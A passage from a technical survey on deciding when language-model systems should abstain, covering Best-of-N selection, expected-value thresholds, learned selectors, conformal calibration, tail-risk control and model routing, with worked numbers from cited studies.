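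A builder with labelled data from representative inputs should start by tuning N, which takes little work and performed about as well as InferenceTimePessimism in the published tests. InferenceTimePessimism is worth the extra work when the scorer is weak and N is too large or too variable to tune. Quantilization suits actions that could cause rare but serious harm, if the base model is known to be safe. A penalty on each candidate is the better choice when independent ratings or repeated simulations give a reliable measure of risk.

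A system can also combine the two approaches by ranking candidates by their pessimistic scores and then choosing at random from the top fraction q. If the risk estimates are good, this fraction will contain better candidates. The quantilization bound holds for any ranking, so expected cost is at most 1/q times the base model's even if the estimates are wrong.

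## Deciding when to give no answer

The rules in the previous sections pick the best available candidate, but on some inputs even that candidate is bad. The system should then abstain, for example by replying that it doesn't know or by passing the question to a person. The builder needs an estimate of the chosen candidate's quality that is comparable across inputs, and a threshold below which the system abstains.

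### The threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs c points and abstaining earns nothing. If the chosen candidate is correct with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero only when

p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 4, its probability of being right must exceed 0.8, and with c = 100, it must exceed 0.99.

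*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also derives the average loss from wrongly deciding whether to answer, which is (1 + c) times the distance between p and the threshold. When errors are heavily penalized, even a small mistake in estimating p can therefore lead to a large loss. At c = 4, answering with p = 0.7 loses half a point on average. At c = 100, answering with p = 0.95 loses about 4 points, although the answer is very probably right.

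Abstaining can also have a downside, such as using the time of the person who takes over. If the penalty for abstaining is a, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c), which is 0.7 when c = 4 and a = 0.5. When quality is a matter of degree, the system should answer if the best candidate's pessimistic score exceeds the value of abstaining on the same scale.

### Why a ranking cannot make this decision

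The threshold applies to an absolute quantity, the chance that an answer is correct, but most reward models learn only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. An excellent response to one prompt and a useless response to another can therefore both score 3.

The top candidate's lead over the second is no better as a guide, because both may be unacceptable. A legal brief that cites one invented case is clearly better than one that cites five, but no lawyer should file either.

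### More candidates, more false acceptances

Suppose the builder has an absolute check that passes 2 percent of bad candidates. If all N candidates are bad and each passes or fails independently, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 18 percent for ten candidates, 48 percent for 32 and 87 percent for 100.

If a system answers only when its best candidate passes a score threshold, drawing more candidates can make a larger share of its answers bad. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and every candidate for them is good and passes. The other half are so hard that every candidate is bad, but each has a 2 percent chance of passing. With one candidate per question, 2 percent of the answers given are bad. With 32 candidates, almost a third are. A threshold set using single samples is therefore far too lenient for Best-of-N.

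The overall false-pass rate grows more slowly with N if the candidates resemble one another, because near copies pass or fail together. The builder can also make the check stricter as N grows. Keeping the overall rate at 2 percent with 32 independent candidates requires a false-pass rate of 0.063 percent per candidate.

Another option is to choose a candidate first and check only that one. If every candidate is wrong, the chance of a false pass then stays at 2 percent for any N, provided the check's errors are unrelated to those of the scorer that made the choice. If the same model scores and checks the candidates, the chance rises with N, because the highest-scoring candidate passes whenever any candidate does.

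### A scorer trained with an outside option

People can supply the missing absolute judgment while they label the training data. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose giving each labeller an outside option, the choice to reject every response shown. Their method learns from these rejections. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a similar label for cases where neither response was valid, but its builders discarded those cases.

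The scorer gives each response a score R, and rejecting everything has a fixed score of 0. The probability that a labeller picks response i is then

exp(R_i) / (1 + sum of exp(R_j) over all the responses shown).

When two responses score 1 and −1, a labeller picks the first 67 percent of the time, the second 9 percent, and neither 24 percent. Because choosing neither has a fixed score of zero, the scores for a prompt can no longer all be shifted by the same amount. A score therefore has the same meaning for every prompt, which is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers the response to nothing.

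Rho and Lee call any response with a positive score R acceptable. A positive score means that more than half of labellers would prefer the response to no response, so this threshold suits a penalty of c = 1. For other penalties, requiring exp(R)/(1 + exp(R)) to exceed c/(1 + c) gives R > ln c, or R > 1.39 for c = 4.

The training data must keep the natural share of rejections. Suppose labellers reject both responses 10 percent of the time and choose each one 45 percent of the time. If the builder resamples the data so that all three outcomes are equally common, every score drops by 1.5, and the system will abstain on many acceptable responses.

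At run time, the system generates candidates in small batches. After each batch it compares the best candidate so far with a threshold, and it stops if the candidate scores higher. If no candidate has passed after the last batch, the system abstains. The threshold rises with the number of candidates generated, for the reason given above. Rho and Lee set it in three steps:

1. Generate 150 responses to each of 500 prompts, and call a prompt hard if significantly fewer than 5 percent of its responses have a positive score. With their settings, that means at most one response in 150.
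2. Pool the scores from the hard prompts and find the share that are at or below zero.
3. For each N, choose the threshold that the best of N such scores would stay below with that same probability.

In their experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for four candidates to 0.75 for 32.

They tested the method on a very small scale. A language model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier defined the true quality of each continuation, and positive continuations counted as acceptable. The classifier's scores, with random noise added, also stood in for labellers. Under a rule that accepted the best candidate if its score was positive, false acceptances rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, even though average true quality also rose. The table gives the results for up to 32 candidates, in percent. The answer rate is the share of prompts the system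 answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

| Rule | Answer rate | Selective risk | Acceptable outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold 0 | 87.5 | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | 86.8 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Two batches of 16, raised thresholds | 55.8 | 5.6 | 34.2 |

Raising the thresholds cut false acceptances by 70 percent, to 63, but the system also withheld a third of its acceptable outputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on c. The stricter rule gives up 486 correct answers to avoid 147 errors, so it is better only if the penalty for an error is more than about 3.3 times the reward for a correct answer. Batches with a threshold of 0 are faster, averaging 6.2 seconds per prompt compared with 8.0.

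These counts add up to 2,000 cases, although Rho and Lee describe a test set of 1,000 prompts. The simulated labels were also very noisy. True scores ran from −1 to 1, so even a perfect continuation would beat rejection only 73 percent of the time, and a rule for c = 4 would reject nearly everything.

A more serious weakness is that the scorer's own ratings determine which prompts count as hard. If it often gives positive scores to bad responses on some prompt, that prompt doesn't count as hard, and those errors never affect the thresholds. The procedure therefore guards against occasional scoring errors but not consistent ones. Human labels on a sample of the accepted outputs would show which kind the scorer makes.

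### Learning which answers to release

A builder can also train a separate selector to predict whether an answer is correct. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with using reinforcement learning to teach the answering model to abstain. They used Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, on short factual questions.

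The selector was trained on four generated answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, with each answer labelled by whether it matched a reference. A small set of added weights learned to predict this label from only the question and the answer. Another 500 questions were used to turn the selector's output into a probability. The system releases an answer if this probability exceeds the required threshold. The baseline works the same way, except that the original model judges its own answer without training for the task.

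The reinforcement learning reward was the score from the basic rule, with all payoffs divided by 1 + c so that they depend only on the threshold t. A correct answer scores 1 − t, an error scores −t, and abstaining scores 0. Terven and colleagues tried four variants, each with three random seeds. One variant kept the error penalty fixed during training.

The table gives averages over thresholds of 65 and 85 percent, which the reinforcement learning had not used. Each cell shows the result for 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, then for 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries.

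| Method | Answer rate (%) | Selective risk (%) | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4, then 57.1 | 42.9, then 74.1 | −14.12, then −27.86 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6, then 10.0 | 22.1, then 48.5 | 0.91, then −2.25 |
| Original model's judgment, calibrated | 20.2, then 10.7 | 23.0, then 63.6 | 2.42, then −3.08 |
| Learned selector | 30.9, then 9.5 | 14.5, then 43.0 | 4.25, then −1.20 |
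| Always abstain | 0 | none | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated baseline and got fewer of them wrong. The gain was 1.83 points (99 percent interval 1.04 to 2.59) and appeared with every seed. Fitting a simple curve to the original model's judgments with the same 8,000 labels brought no improvement, so the selector had learned something new about the answers.

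On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than a system that never answers. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one 79 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the original model's judgment. But as with reward models, a useful ranking did not guarantee accurate values. The selector's probabilities, which came from TriviaQA, were too high. Only 54 percent of the answers released at the 65 percent threshold were correct, and only 66 percent at the 85 percent threshold. A builder who moves to a new kind of question should expect to recalibrate on labelled examples of it. The next section explains which thresholds then carry a statistical guarantee.

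Strict grading accounts for some of the failure. A person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 the grading program had marked wrong were right. Correcting them raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.40 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the review covered only a small part of the test.

The differences among the reinforcement-learning variants were inconclusive and often changed sign between seeds. One likely difficulty, according to Terven and colleagues, is that the model learns about the penalty for errors only when some of the responses sampled for a question abstain. The model learns by comparing the rewards of those responses, and if all of them are answers, raising t lowers every reward by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged.

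The comparison is not fair because the reinforcement learning used 504 questions and the selector used 2,000, although the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 24 hours of computing and the three selector runs took 2. Terven and colleagues also note that they tested only one model family, short English questions and three seeds. The selector judged one answer per question, so builders using Best-of-N cannot infer from its error rates how it would perform on an answer chosen from 32 candidates.

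### When an agent should ignore its memory

A model can abstain from acting as well as from answering. A coding agent may store records of past bugs and their fixes, and retrieve the most similar one when a new error appears. Iscan (2026), in *Learning When to Remember*, found that this often misled an agent working on a Python project. A locked database and an out-of-date database structure produced almost the same log, but the first required closing a connection and the second running an update. A wrong fix can make the project worse, whereas an agent with no memory can still reason from the error itself.

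Iscan's controller treats each retrieved record as a candidate. It can give the agent the best record, a summary of several, or none, and it can also ask for feedback. It bases the choice on 16 features, including the gap between the two best matches, whether commands and file paths agree, and how often similar records have been wrong before. In its reward, a verified fix earns 2 points, an accepted suggestion 1 and a correct refusal 0.5, while a wrong record costs 4. If a good record earns both of the first two rewards, using a record pays only when it is right with a probability above

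4.5/7.5 = 0.6.

The tests replayed stored cases on one computer, without a live agent. On 32 misleading cases, plain retrieval supplied a record every time, and 75 percent of the cases counted as false positives. The learned controller supplied no records. But plain retrieval with a simple abstention threshold also had no false positives, so these cases do not show that the controller is necessary. Zero failures in 32 cases is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9 percent.

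In a second test of 56 cases, some of which had a usable record, the controller refused every time, wrongly in 24 of them. It did better than the simple threshold in a replay of 40 events with each of two seeds, succeeding 62.5 percent of the time against 35 percent, with safe refusals counted as successes. A separate run of 200 decisions, which also used replay labels, gave 60.5 percent against 35 percent. When Iscan removed the options to refuse, the false-positive rate in the replay rose from 0 to 17.5 percent. The evidence supports giving the agent a "no memory" action, but it is too limited to show how the agent should choose that action.

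### Whether a model weighs a stated risk

A model that has been told the penalty for an error may still answer when it should refuse, so such instructions may not replace a separate selector. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on multiple-choice questions. The models were told how answers would be scored and could refuse. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and an error lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6 to 42 percent of the questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems.

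The models could do the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues presented the same payoffs as a pure gamble among four options, with no question to answer, the models refused to gamble 93 to 99 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the models fail when they must answer a question, estimate their confidence and weigh the payoffs all at once.

One method splits the work into three prompts. The model answers the question in the first, estimates the chance that the answer is right in the second, and uses that estimate and the payoffs in the third to decide whether to submit the answer. When a wrong answer lost 8 points, this raised the average score on GPQA from −3.47 to −1.31 per question. A single prompt that listed the same steps hardly helped. In most cases, scores were higher when the second prompt included the chosen letter without the reasoning behind it. Including the reasoning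 tended to make the models overconfident.

Even a score of −1.31 is worse than refusing every question. The split prompts also lowered scores slightly when the penalty c for a wrong answer was small, because the models still refused some questions on which a blind guess would have raised their expected score. With four options, a blind guess does so whenever c is below one third, so Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases.

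In later tests, newer models responded even less, although the penalties were larger. Wang and colleagues tested ten models released in 2025 with penalties between 0.1 and 100 points. The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed very little. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested eleven models with penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions while getting more than 10 percent wrong.

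Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold c/(1 + c) outside the model, using the model's stated confidence. This improved every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. They conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to use it.

Their figures support only part of that conclusion. For penalties of 10 or more, all ten models still scored below zero on this exam after the correction, so always abstaining would have scored higher. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91 percent, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points on average. A model like that needs a better estimate of p as well as a better decision rule. On the easier GPQA questions, nine of the ten models had positive average scores across all penalties after the correction.

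None of these tests includes the newest models, which may respond more sensibly to stated penalties. A builder can check this quickly by asking the same questions with c = 1 and c = 100 and comparing the answer rates. If the rates barely differ, the builder has to apply the threshold outside the model.

### Training with a penalty for errors

Training on problems with checkable answers usually gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues replace this with a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for an error.

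They first trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. Without a penalty, the model got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty c between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2 percent, and the model abstained on 5 to 10 percent of the easier puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the harder ones. With c = 20, it abstained on everything.

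On the harder MATH problems, with a model of 4 billion parameters, the trade-off was more gradual. The figures are percentages of all problems.

| Training penalty | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | near 0 |
| c = 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | about 6 |
| c = 10 | 62.9 | 2.75 | 34.4 |

Training with c = 1 almost halved the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by only one percentage point. It is the better choice when the penalty for an error is more than a fifth of the reward for a correct answer. The model trained with c = 10 becomes better only when the penalty is more than about seven times as much.

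A model trained with one error penalty does not become more cautious when the penalty rises. The model trained with c = 1 has a negative average score once the penalty exceeds 14 points, because its 6.25 percent of errors then outweigh its correct answers. For the model trained with c = 10, this happens at about 23 points. At a penalty of 100, both would score far below a system that always abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, but it responded only weakly to the penalty and did not match the separately trained models. Terven and colleagues saw a similarly weak response in two of their variants, one of which had trained with a fixed error penalty. Raising the stated threshold from 65 to 85 percent lowered the answer rate of these variants by only about 2 percentage points.

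A trained abstention can also trigger another attempt. On the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues raised accuracy from 77.5 to 92.5 percent by asking the same model again each time it abstained. Retrying helps when the model can sometimes solve the problem. But if it can't, asking until it answers gives it repeated chances to be wrong, just like checking 32 bad candidates. A builder who wants abstention to protect against wrong answers should limit the number of attempts.

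### Conflicting results on controlling the answer rate

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much less control over abstention than Mohamadi and colleagues did. They trained three models on three sets of factual questions using TruthRL, another method with a ternary reward. A correct answer earned 1, an error earned −1, and the reward for abstaining was varied between −0.5 and 0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the answer rate moved by less than 5 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction.

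Different incentive sizes may explain part of the disagreement. With TruthRL's rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the probability of being correct, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the reward for abstaining. Its three settings therefore correspond to thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 percent. The penalties that Mohamadi and colleagues used on MATH correspond to thresholds from 0 to 91 percent, and much of the change in their results came at the top of that range. The tasks also differ, since a model can check its work on a math problem but has no comparable way to check whether it remembers a fact. Nobody has run both sets of rewards on the same models and questions, so the disagreement is unresolved.

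Zhang and colleagues also question what abstention training adds. A model that answers fewer questions will usually make fewer errors, so they compare methods at the same answer rate. Any difference in selective risk must then come from better answers or better choices about which answers to withhold. To assess those choices, they measure the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. This share was 84.3 percent for TruthRL and 84.6 percent for the original model using semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the meanings of several sampled answers vary, to choose which answers to withhold. Since the two shares were nearly equal, TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

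They therefore propose training the model for accuracy alone and adding a selector afterwards. Their best selector is a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations. The probe's selective risk averaged 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's at equal answer rates and was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The probe's advantage was 5 points on Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, but TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models.

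A separate selector is therefore easier to justify on practical grounds than on accuracy. Developers can change its threshold for each application without retraining the model, whereas a model trained to abstain answers a roughly fixed share of questions. Semantic entropy also suits a system that already generates N candidates, because the only extra step is comparing their meanings. However, a model that repeats the same mistake in every sample will look certain by this measure.

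Adjusting the threshold is not enough to make very high stakes manageable. With c = 100, the released answers must be right more than 99 percent of the time, and a builder needs to check about 300 of them and find no errors to be 95 percent confident of that accuracy. Abstention can also harm people who depend on getting an answer, and an attacker may try to cause it.

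## Setting thresholds when inputs come from a fixed distribution

The threshold c/(1 + c) from the previous section works only if the system accurately estimates its chance of being right. If it doesn't, the builder can instead run the system on a sample of inputs, have people mark each output right or wrong, and choose the most lenient threshold that keeps errors within a target. This procedure, called conformal calibration, guarantees the target error rate however poor the scorer is, because a poor scorer only makes the system abstain more often.

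### Exchangeability

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the next input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next input is then no more likely to be the hardest than any calibration example is. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable, but calibration questions from last year may not be exchangeable with today's.

Ten responses to each of 20 prompts count as 20 examples, not 200, because responses to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. In *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a whole batch of responses as one example. For each of J past batches, they find the lowest filter strictness at which the remaining responses meet some requirement. They use the K-th smallest of these values, where K is (1 − α)(J + 1) rounded up. With 19 batches and α = 0.1, that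 is the 18th smallest, and a new batch meets the requirement with at least 90 percent probability. The proof assumes that a batch that meets the requirement still meets it under a stricter filter. One of their requirements, a gap in severity between the worst responses removed and the worst ones kept, can violate this assumption because a stricter filter may remove additional harmless responses, which narrows the gap.

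### A worked example

Suppose a builder wants the system to give a wrong answer on at most 10 percent of inputs and has 19 labelled inputs. The system selects one output for each, and four are wrong, with pessimistic scores of 0.91, 0.74, 0.52 and 0.30.

1. Find the largest number of errors k for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. Here (k + 1)/20 ≤ 0.1, so k = 1.
2. Take the (k + 1)-th highest score among the wrong outputs, which is 0.74.
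3. Answer only when the selected output scores above 0.74. One of the 19 calibration outputs is then a released error.

The next input produces a released error only if its output is wrong and scores above 0.74. That output would then rank first or second by score among the wrong outputs from all 20 inputs. At most two of the 20 inputs have outputs with those ranks, and each input is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a released error is at most 2/20.

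*SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a method for translating English into formal logic, notes that no threshold can certify a risk below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled inputs. With nine labelled inputs, a 10 percent target allows no errors on them, and with eight the system has to abstain on everything. A 1 percent target needs at least 99.

The 10 percent is a share of all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers half of them, its selective risk could be 20 percent. The 10 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the true error rate varies widely between small sets. If the system would be wrong on more than 20 percent of inputs without a threshold, 42 percent of calibration sets of this size give a true error rate above 10 percent, and 8 percent give one above 20 percent.

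### How many labels a stronger guarantee needs

A builder who calibrates only once may want a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets, not just on average. The threshold's true selective risk should then be at most α for all but a share δ of calibration sets. To test a threshold fixed in advance, the builder counts the errors among the calibration outputs above it. The threshold passes if a selective risk of α would give a probability of at most δ of seeing that many errors or fewer. With no errors among m outputs, the condition is (1 − α)^m ≤ δ. The table gives the requirement when α and δ are both 10 percent.

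| Errors among released outputs | Released outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22 |
| 1 | 38 |
| 2 | 52 |
| 3 | 65 |

Two errors in 45 released outputs is an observed error rate of 4.4 percent, but this is too little evidence that the true rate meets a 10 percent target.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the most lenient one that passes makes it more likely that an unsafe threshold passes by chance, so δ has to cover all the tests. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) calculates that dividing δ among 20 thresholds raises the number of released outputs required, all of them error-free, from 22 to 51, or to 104 for a 5 percent target. A less demanding method is to fix the thresholds and their order using other data, test them from strict to lenient, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ, because the procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first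 unsafe one in the order passes.

Very strict thresholds release too few outputs to pass any test, so Balaji starts at a threshold that should release enough. The experiment used seven open models on GSM8K problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. The target was three-quarters of each model's error rate. Testing thresholds in order from this starting point raised the average answer rate from 5 to 16 percent.

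When no threshold passes, the system abstains on everything, which counts as a success under the guarantee. A procedure that rarely finds a threshold can therefore satisfy the guarantee even if most of the thresholds it finds are too lenient. In one of Balaji's simulations, the standard procedure found a threshold for only 0.4 percent of calibration sets, and 69 percent of those thresholds let the risk exceed the target. The excess was usually small, with a median between 4 and 12 percent of the target in most settings.

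The builder can estimate beforehand how often calibration will succeed. Balaji simulated a model that is wrong 16 percent of the time, with a target error rate of 12 percent. If the scorer ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 76 percent of the time, about 200 labelled problems usually produced a threshold, and about 500 were enough to release half of the answers. With a scorer that did so 66 percent of the time, even 3,000 problems were not enough to release half.

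### Calibrating the output of the whole procedure

The calibration outputs must come from the same selection procedure that the system will use, because a threshold fitted to single samples is too lenient after Best-of-N. This happens even when a scorer gives accurate probabilities for single responses. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined responses to which its 9-billion-parameter verifier gave an 80 to 90 percent chance of being correct. In this range, 92 percent of individual responses were correct, compared with only 78 percent of Best-of-32 winners.

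In a test of Best-of-16 with 67 combinations of generating model and verifier, thresholds were set for a 5 percent error rate. The observed error rate exceeded that target in 44 combinations when the thresholds were certified on single responses, and in none when they were certified on selected responses.

The other candidates' scores help show how much of the winner's score is luck. If one response scores 0.9 and the rest score about 0.2, the question is probably hard, and the 0.9 is less trustworthy than if every response had scored 0.9. For Best-of-N, Zhuang and colleagues predict correctness from the winner's confidence, the candidates' average score, N and ln N. Across 184 settings, which also included routing between models, this kind of recalibration reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from up to 20.5 percentage points to at most 2.7.

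Correct calibration can also show that no useful threshold exists. Balaji applied Best-of-32 to two models, with 74 and 122 calibration problems. With thresholds fitted to single samples, the error rate among released answers rose, in one case from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. Calibrating on the selected answers restored the guarantee, but the answer rate fell to 0.5 percent or less in three of the four main cases. It rose only for the strongest scorer, from 9 to 22 percent, because selection had made that model's answers more accurate.

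Any change to N or to the penalty weight λ requires recalibration, because it can change the winning candidate and its score. The builder should also choose λ on different data from the data used to set the threshold. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses three separate sets of data to choose an uncertainty weight, calibrate the threshold and evaluate the result. In its method, raising the weight at a fixed threshold can only add answers to the returned set. This may not hold when the threshold is recalibrated for each weight, so a builder cannot predict the effect of a new weight from the old threshold.

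Saving every calibration candidate with its scores makes recalibration less work. The builder can replay the selection with another λ or a smaller N and label only the newly selected outputs. This fails if the threshold influences what the model generates. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that each combination of scorer and threshold would then need new calibration data, and proposes avoiding this by reusing samples generated without the threshold.

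### Conformal Tail Risk Control

An error rate counts a mildly rude answer and a violent threat as one error each. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead limit how bad the worst cases are. Their main measure is CVaR, which an earlier section used to rank single candidates. Here it is the average harm over the worst fraction of prompts, such as the worst tenth, as people would rate it. Higher ratings mean more harm. The calibration has five steps:

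1. Generate a candidate set for each calibration prompt, and collect a machine score and a human rating for every candidate.
2. For a threshold t, keep the candidates with machine scores below t. Raising t can only add candidates, so the kept sets are nested.
3. Record the worst human rating in each kept set, or zero if the set is empty.
4. Compute the CVaR of these ratings over all calibration prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
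5. Raise t from its strictest value and stop before the result exceeds the target.

In use, the system returns a candidate with a machine score below t and abstains if there is none.

For example, suppose three responses to a prompt have machine scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 and human ratings of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.2. At t = 0.2, only the first response remains, and the recorded harm is 0.05. At t = 0.5, all three remain, and the recorded harm is 0.6. The second response's machine score is too low, but the calibration uses the human rating, so the error leads to a stricter threshold.

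The calibration records the worst rating in each set, so the guarantee holds however the system chooses among the kept candidates. The builder can return the one with the highest reward without recalibrating. The disadvantage is that people would have to rate many candidates, up to 192,000 for 6,000 calibration prompts with up to 32 candidates each.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the margin in the fourth step:

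| Method | How it works | When it is valid | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-statistic | Treats CVaR as a weighted average of sorted ratings and adds a margin from the normal distribution | Approximately, in large samples | Lowest |
| Berk–Jones | Bounds the whole distribution of ratings, more tightly at the extremes | At any sample size | Between the other two |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) | Bounds the whole distribution with the same margin everywhere | At any sample size | Highest |

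For the worst tenth of prompts and 95 percent confidence, the L-statistic margin is 1.645 × 10 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings after raising every rating below the 90th percentile to that percentile. With s = 0.03 and n = 1,000 prompts, the margin is 0.016, so the estimate must be at most 0.234 to meet a target of 0.25.

The DKW margin is much larger. With 6,000 prompts, it is 1.75 percentage points, so the method assigns the worst possible rating to the top 1.75 percent of prompts. These make up 17.5 percent of the worst tenth, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the bound can never fall below 0.175, even if every response is harmless. For the worst half of prompts, the floor is 0.035. This helps explain why the L-statistic's advantage grew as Chen and colleagues focused on a smaller tail.

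The theorem for the L-statistic holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit, although the paper claims guarantees at any sample size. With 100 prompts, the worst tenth contains only ten ratings, so the normal approximation may be poor. A builder with so few prompts can use Berk–Jones instead, though this leads to more abstention.

The experiments used 10,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta. Filters removed low-quality and near-duplicate responses. A toxicity classifier called Detoxify, rather than people, supplied the "human" ratings, and versions of it retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. All three methods kept CVaR below the target on held-out prompts. This supports the statistical method, but the tests did not include the disagreement and inconsistency of real raters.

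The retrained scorers had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the "human" ratings. When the correlation was higher, the system had to generate fewer responses before one passed. A scorer that often underrates harm needs a strict threshold, which also rejects many harmless responses. If a response passes with probability p, the system needs 1/p attempts on average. A few difficult prompts can account for most of the attempts. If p is 0.5 for 90 percent of prompts and 0.01 for the rest, the average across all prompts is 11.8 attempts, compared with two for the easier prompts.

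To reduce computation, Chen and colleagues suggest generating responses one at a time and returning the first that passes. This doesn't fully match the calibration, which records an abstention with no harm when every candidate for a prompt fails. A system that keeps generating responses will instead eventually return one. To keep the guarantee, the system should abstain if no response passes within the number of attempts used in calibration.

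### Choosing prompts and models

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) earlier applied similar bounds to the choice of a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each user's message. The method keeps only the prompts whose risk has an acceptable upper bound, then picks the most helpful one. A chatbot test with 20 prompts and 3,500 examples required a toxicity score of at most 0.05 at the 92.5th percentile. On held-out data, the prompt with the highest average reward exceeded this limit, while the prompt the method chose met it.

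A system can also choose which model to call. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) describes a router that aims to minimize the cost of the calls while satisfying the user on at least a fraction 1 − ε of T requests, with probability at least 1 − δ. The router learns from the user's reaction to each answer, so it needs no separate calibration set. The method assumes that prompts are drawn independently from one distribution and that there is a fallback model with a known satisfaction rate above the target.

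The router keeps a running measure of how far satisfaction has fallen behind the target plus a safety margin. For each request, it picks the model with the lowest value of

price − deficit × optimistic estimate of satisfaction.

The estimate is optimistic so that the router tries models it has little data on. After a run of dissatisfied users, the deficit is large and the router favours better, more expensive models. In 1,000 simulated trials with an 80 percent target, the method met the target almost every time, but almost never did without the deficit or the safety margin.

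The theorem gives little assurance for short runs. With an 80 percent target and δ = 0.05, it prescribes a margin of 47 percentage points after 1,000 requests, which raises the buffered target to 127 percent. The buffered target falls below 100 percent only after about 5,500 requests. The test with real language models used 100 queries and simulated the users' satisfaction, so we don't know how the router would perform with real users.

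### Averages over inputs

All these guarantees apply to a population of inputs, not to individual users, as Zollo and colleagues state of their own bounds. Suppose a system is wrong on 3 percent of questions in English and 23 percent of questions in other languages. If 90 percent of questions are in English, the overall error rate is 5 percent, so a 5 percent guarantee holds even though people who ask in other languages get much worse service.

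A builder can calibrate a separate threshold for each group that the system can recognize. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops guarantees of this kind. Each group needs its own calibration data, so under Balaji's requirement of 51 error-free released outputs, ten groups would need at least 510, plus labels for the outputs that the thresholds reject. Each guarantee still holds only on average over its group.

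### Drift and monitoring

Ordinary changes in what users ask can break exchangeability, even without an attacker. Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on grade-school math to other reasoning tasks, in 72 combinations of model, task and scorer. The error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder and in none of the 27 where it was easier. This error rate was typically 94 percent of the rate with no threshold, so the thresholds barely reduced it.

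If only the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting the calibration data can help. Zollo and colleagues bounded the median toxicity of responses to potentially harmful requests using labelled data from ordinary conversations and unlabelled examples of the new requests. Without reweighting, the upper bound was 0.00078, which failed because it was just below the true value of 0.00083. The reweighted bound held but was nearly 19 times the true value. The method also assumes that the same input carries the same risk as before, which is false if users' standards or the model have changed.

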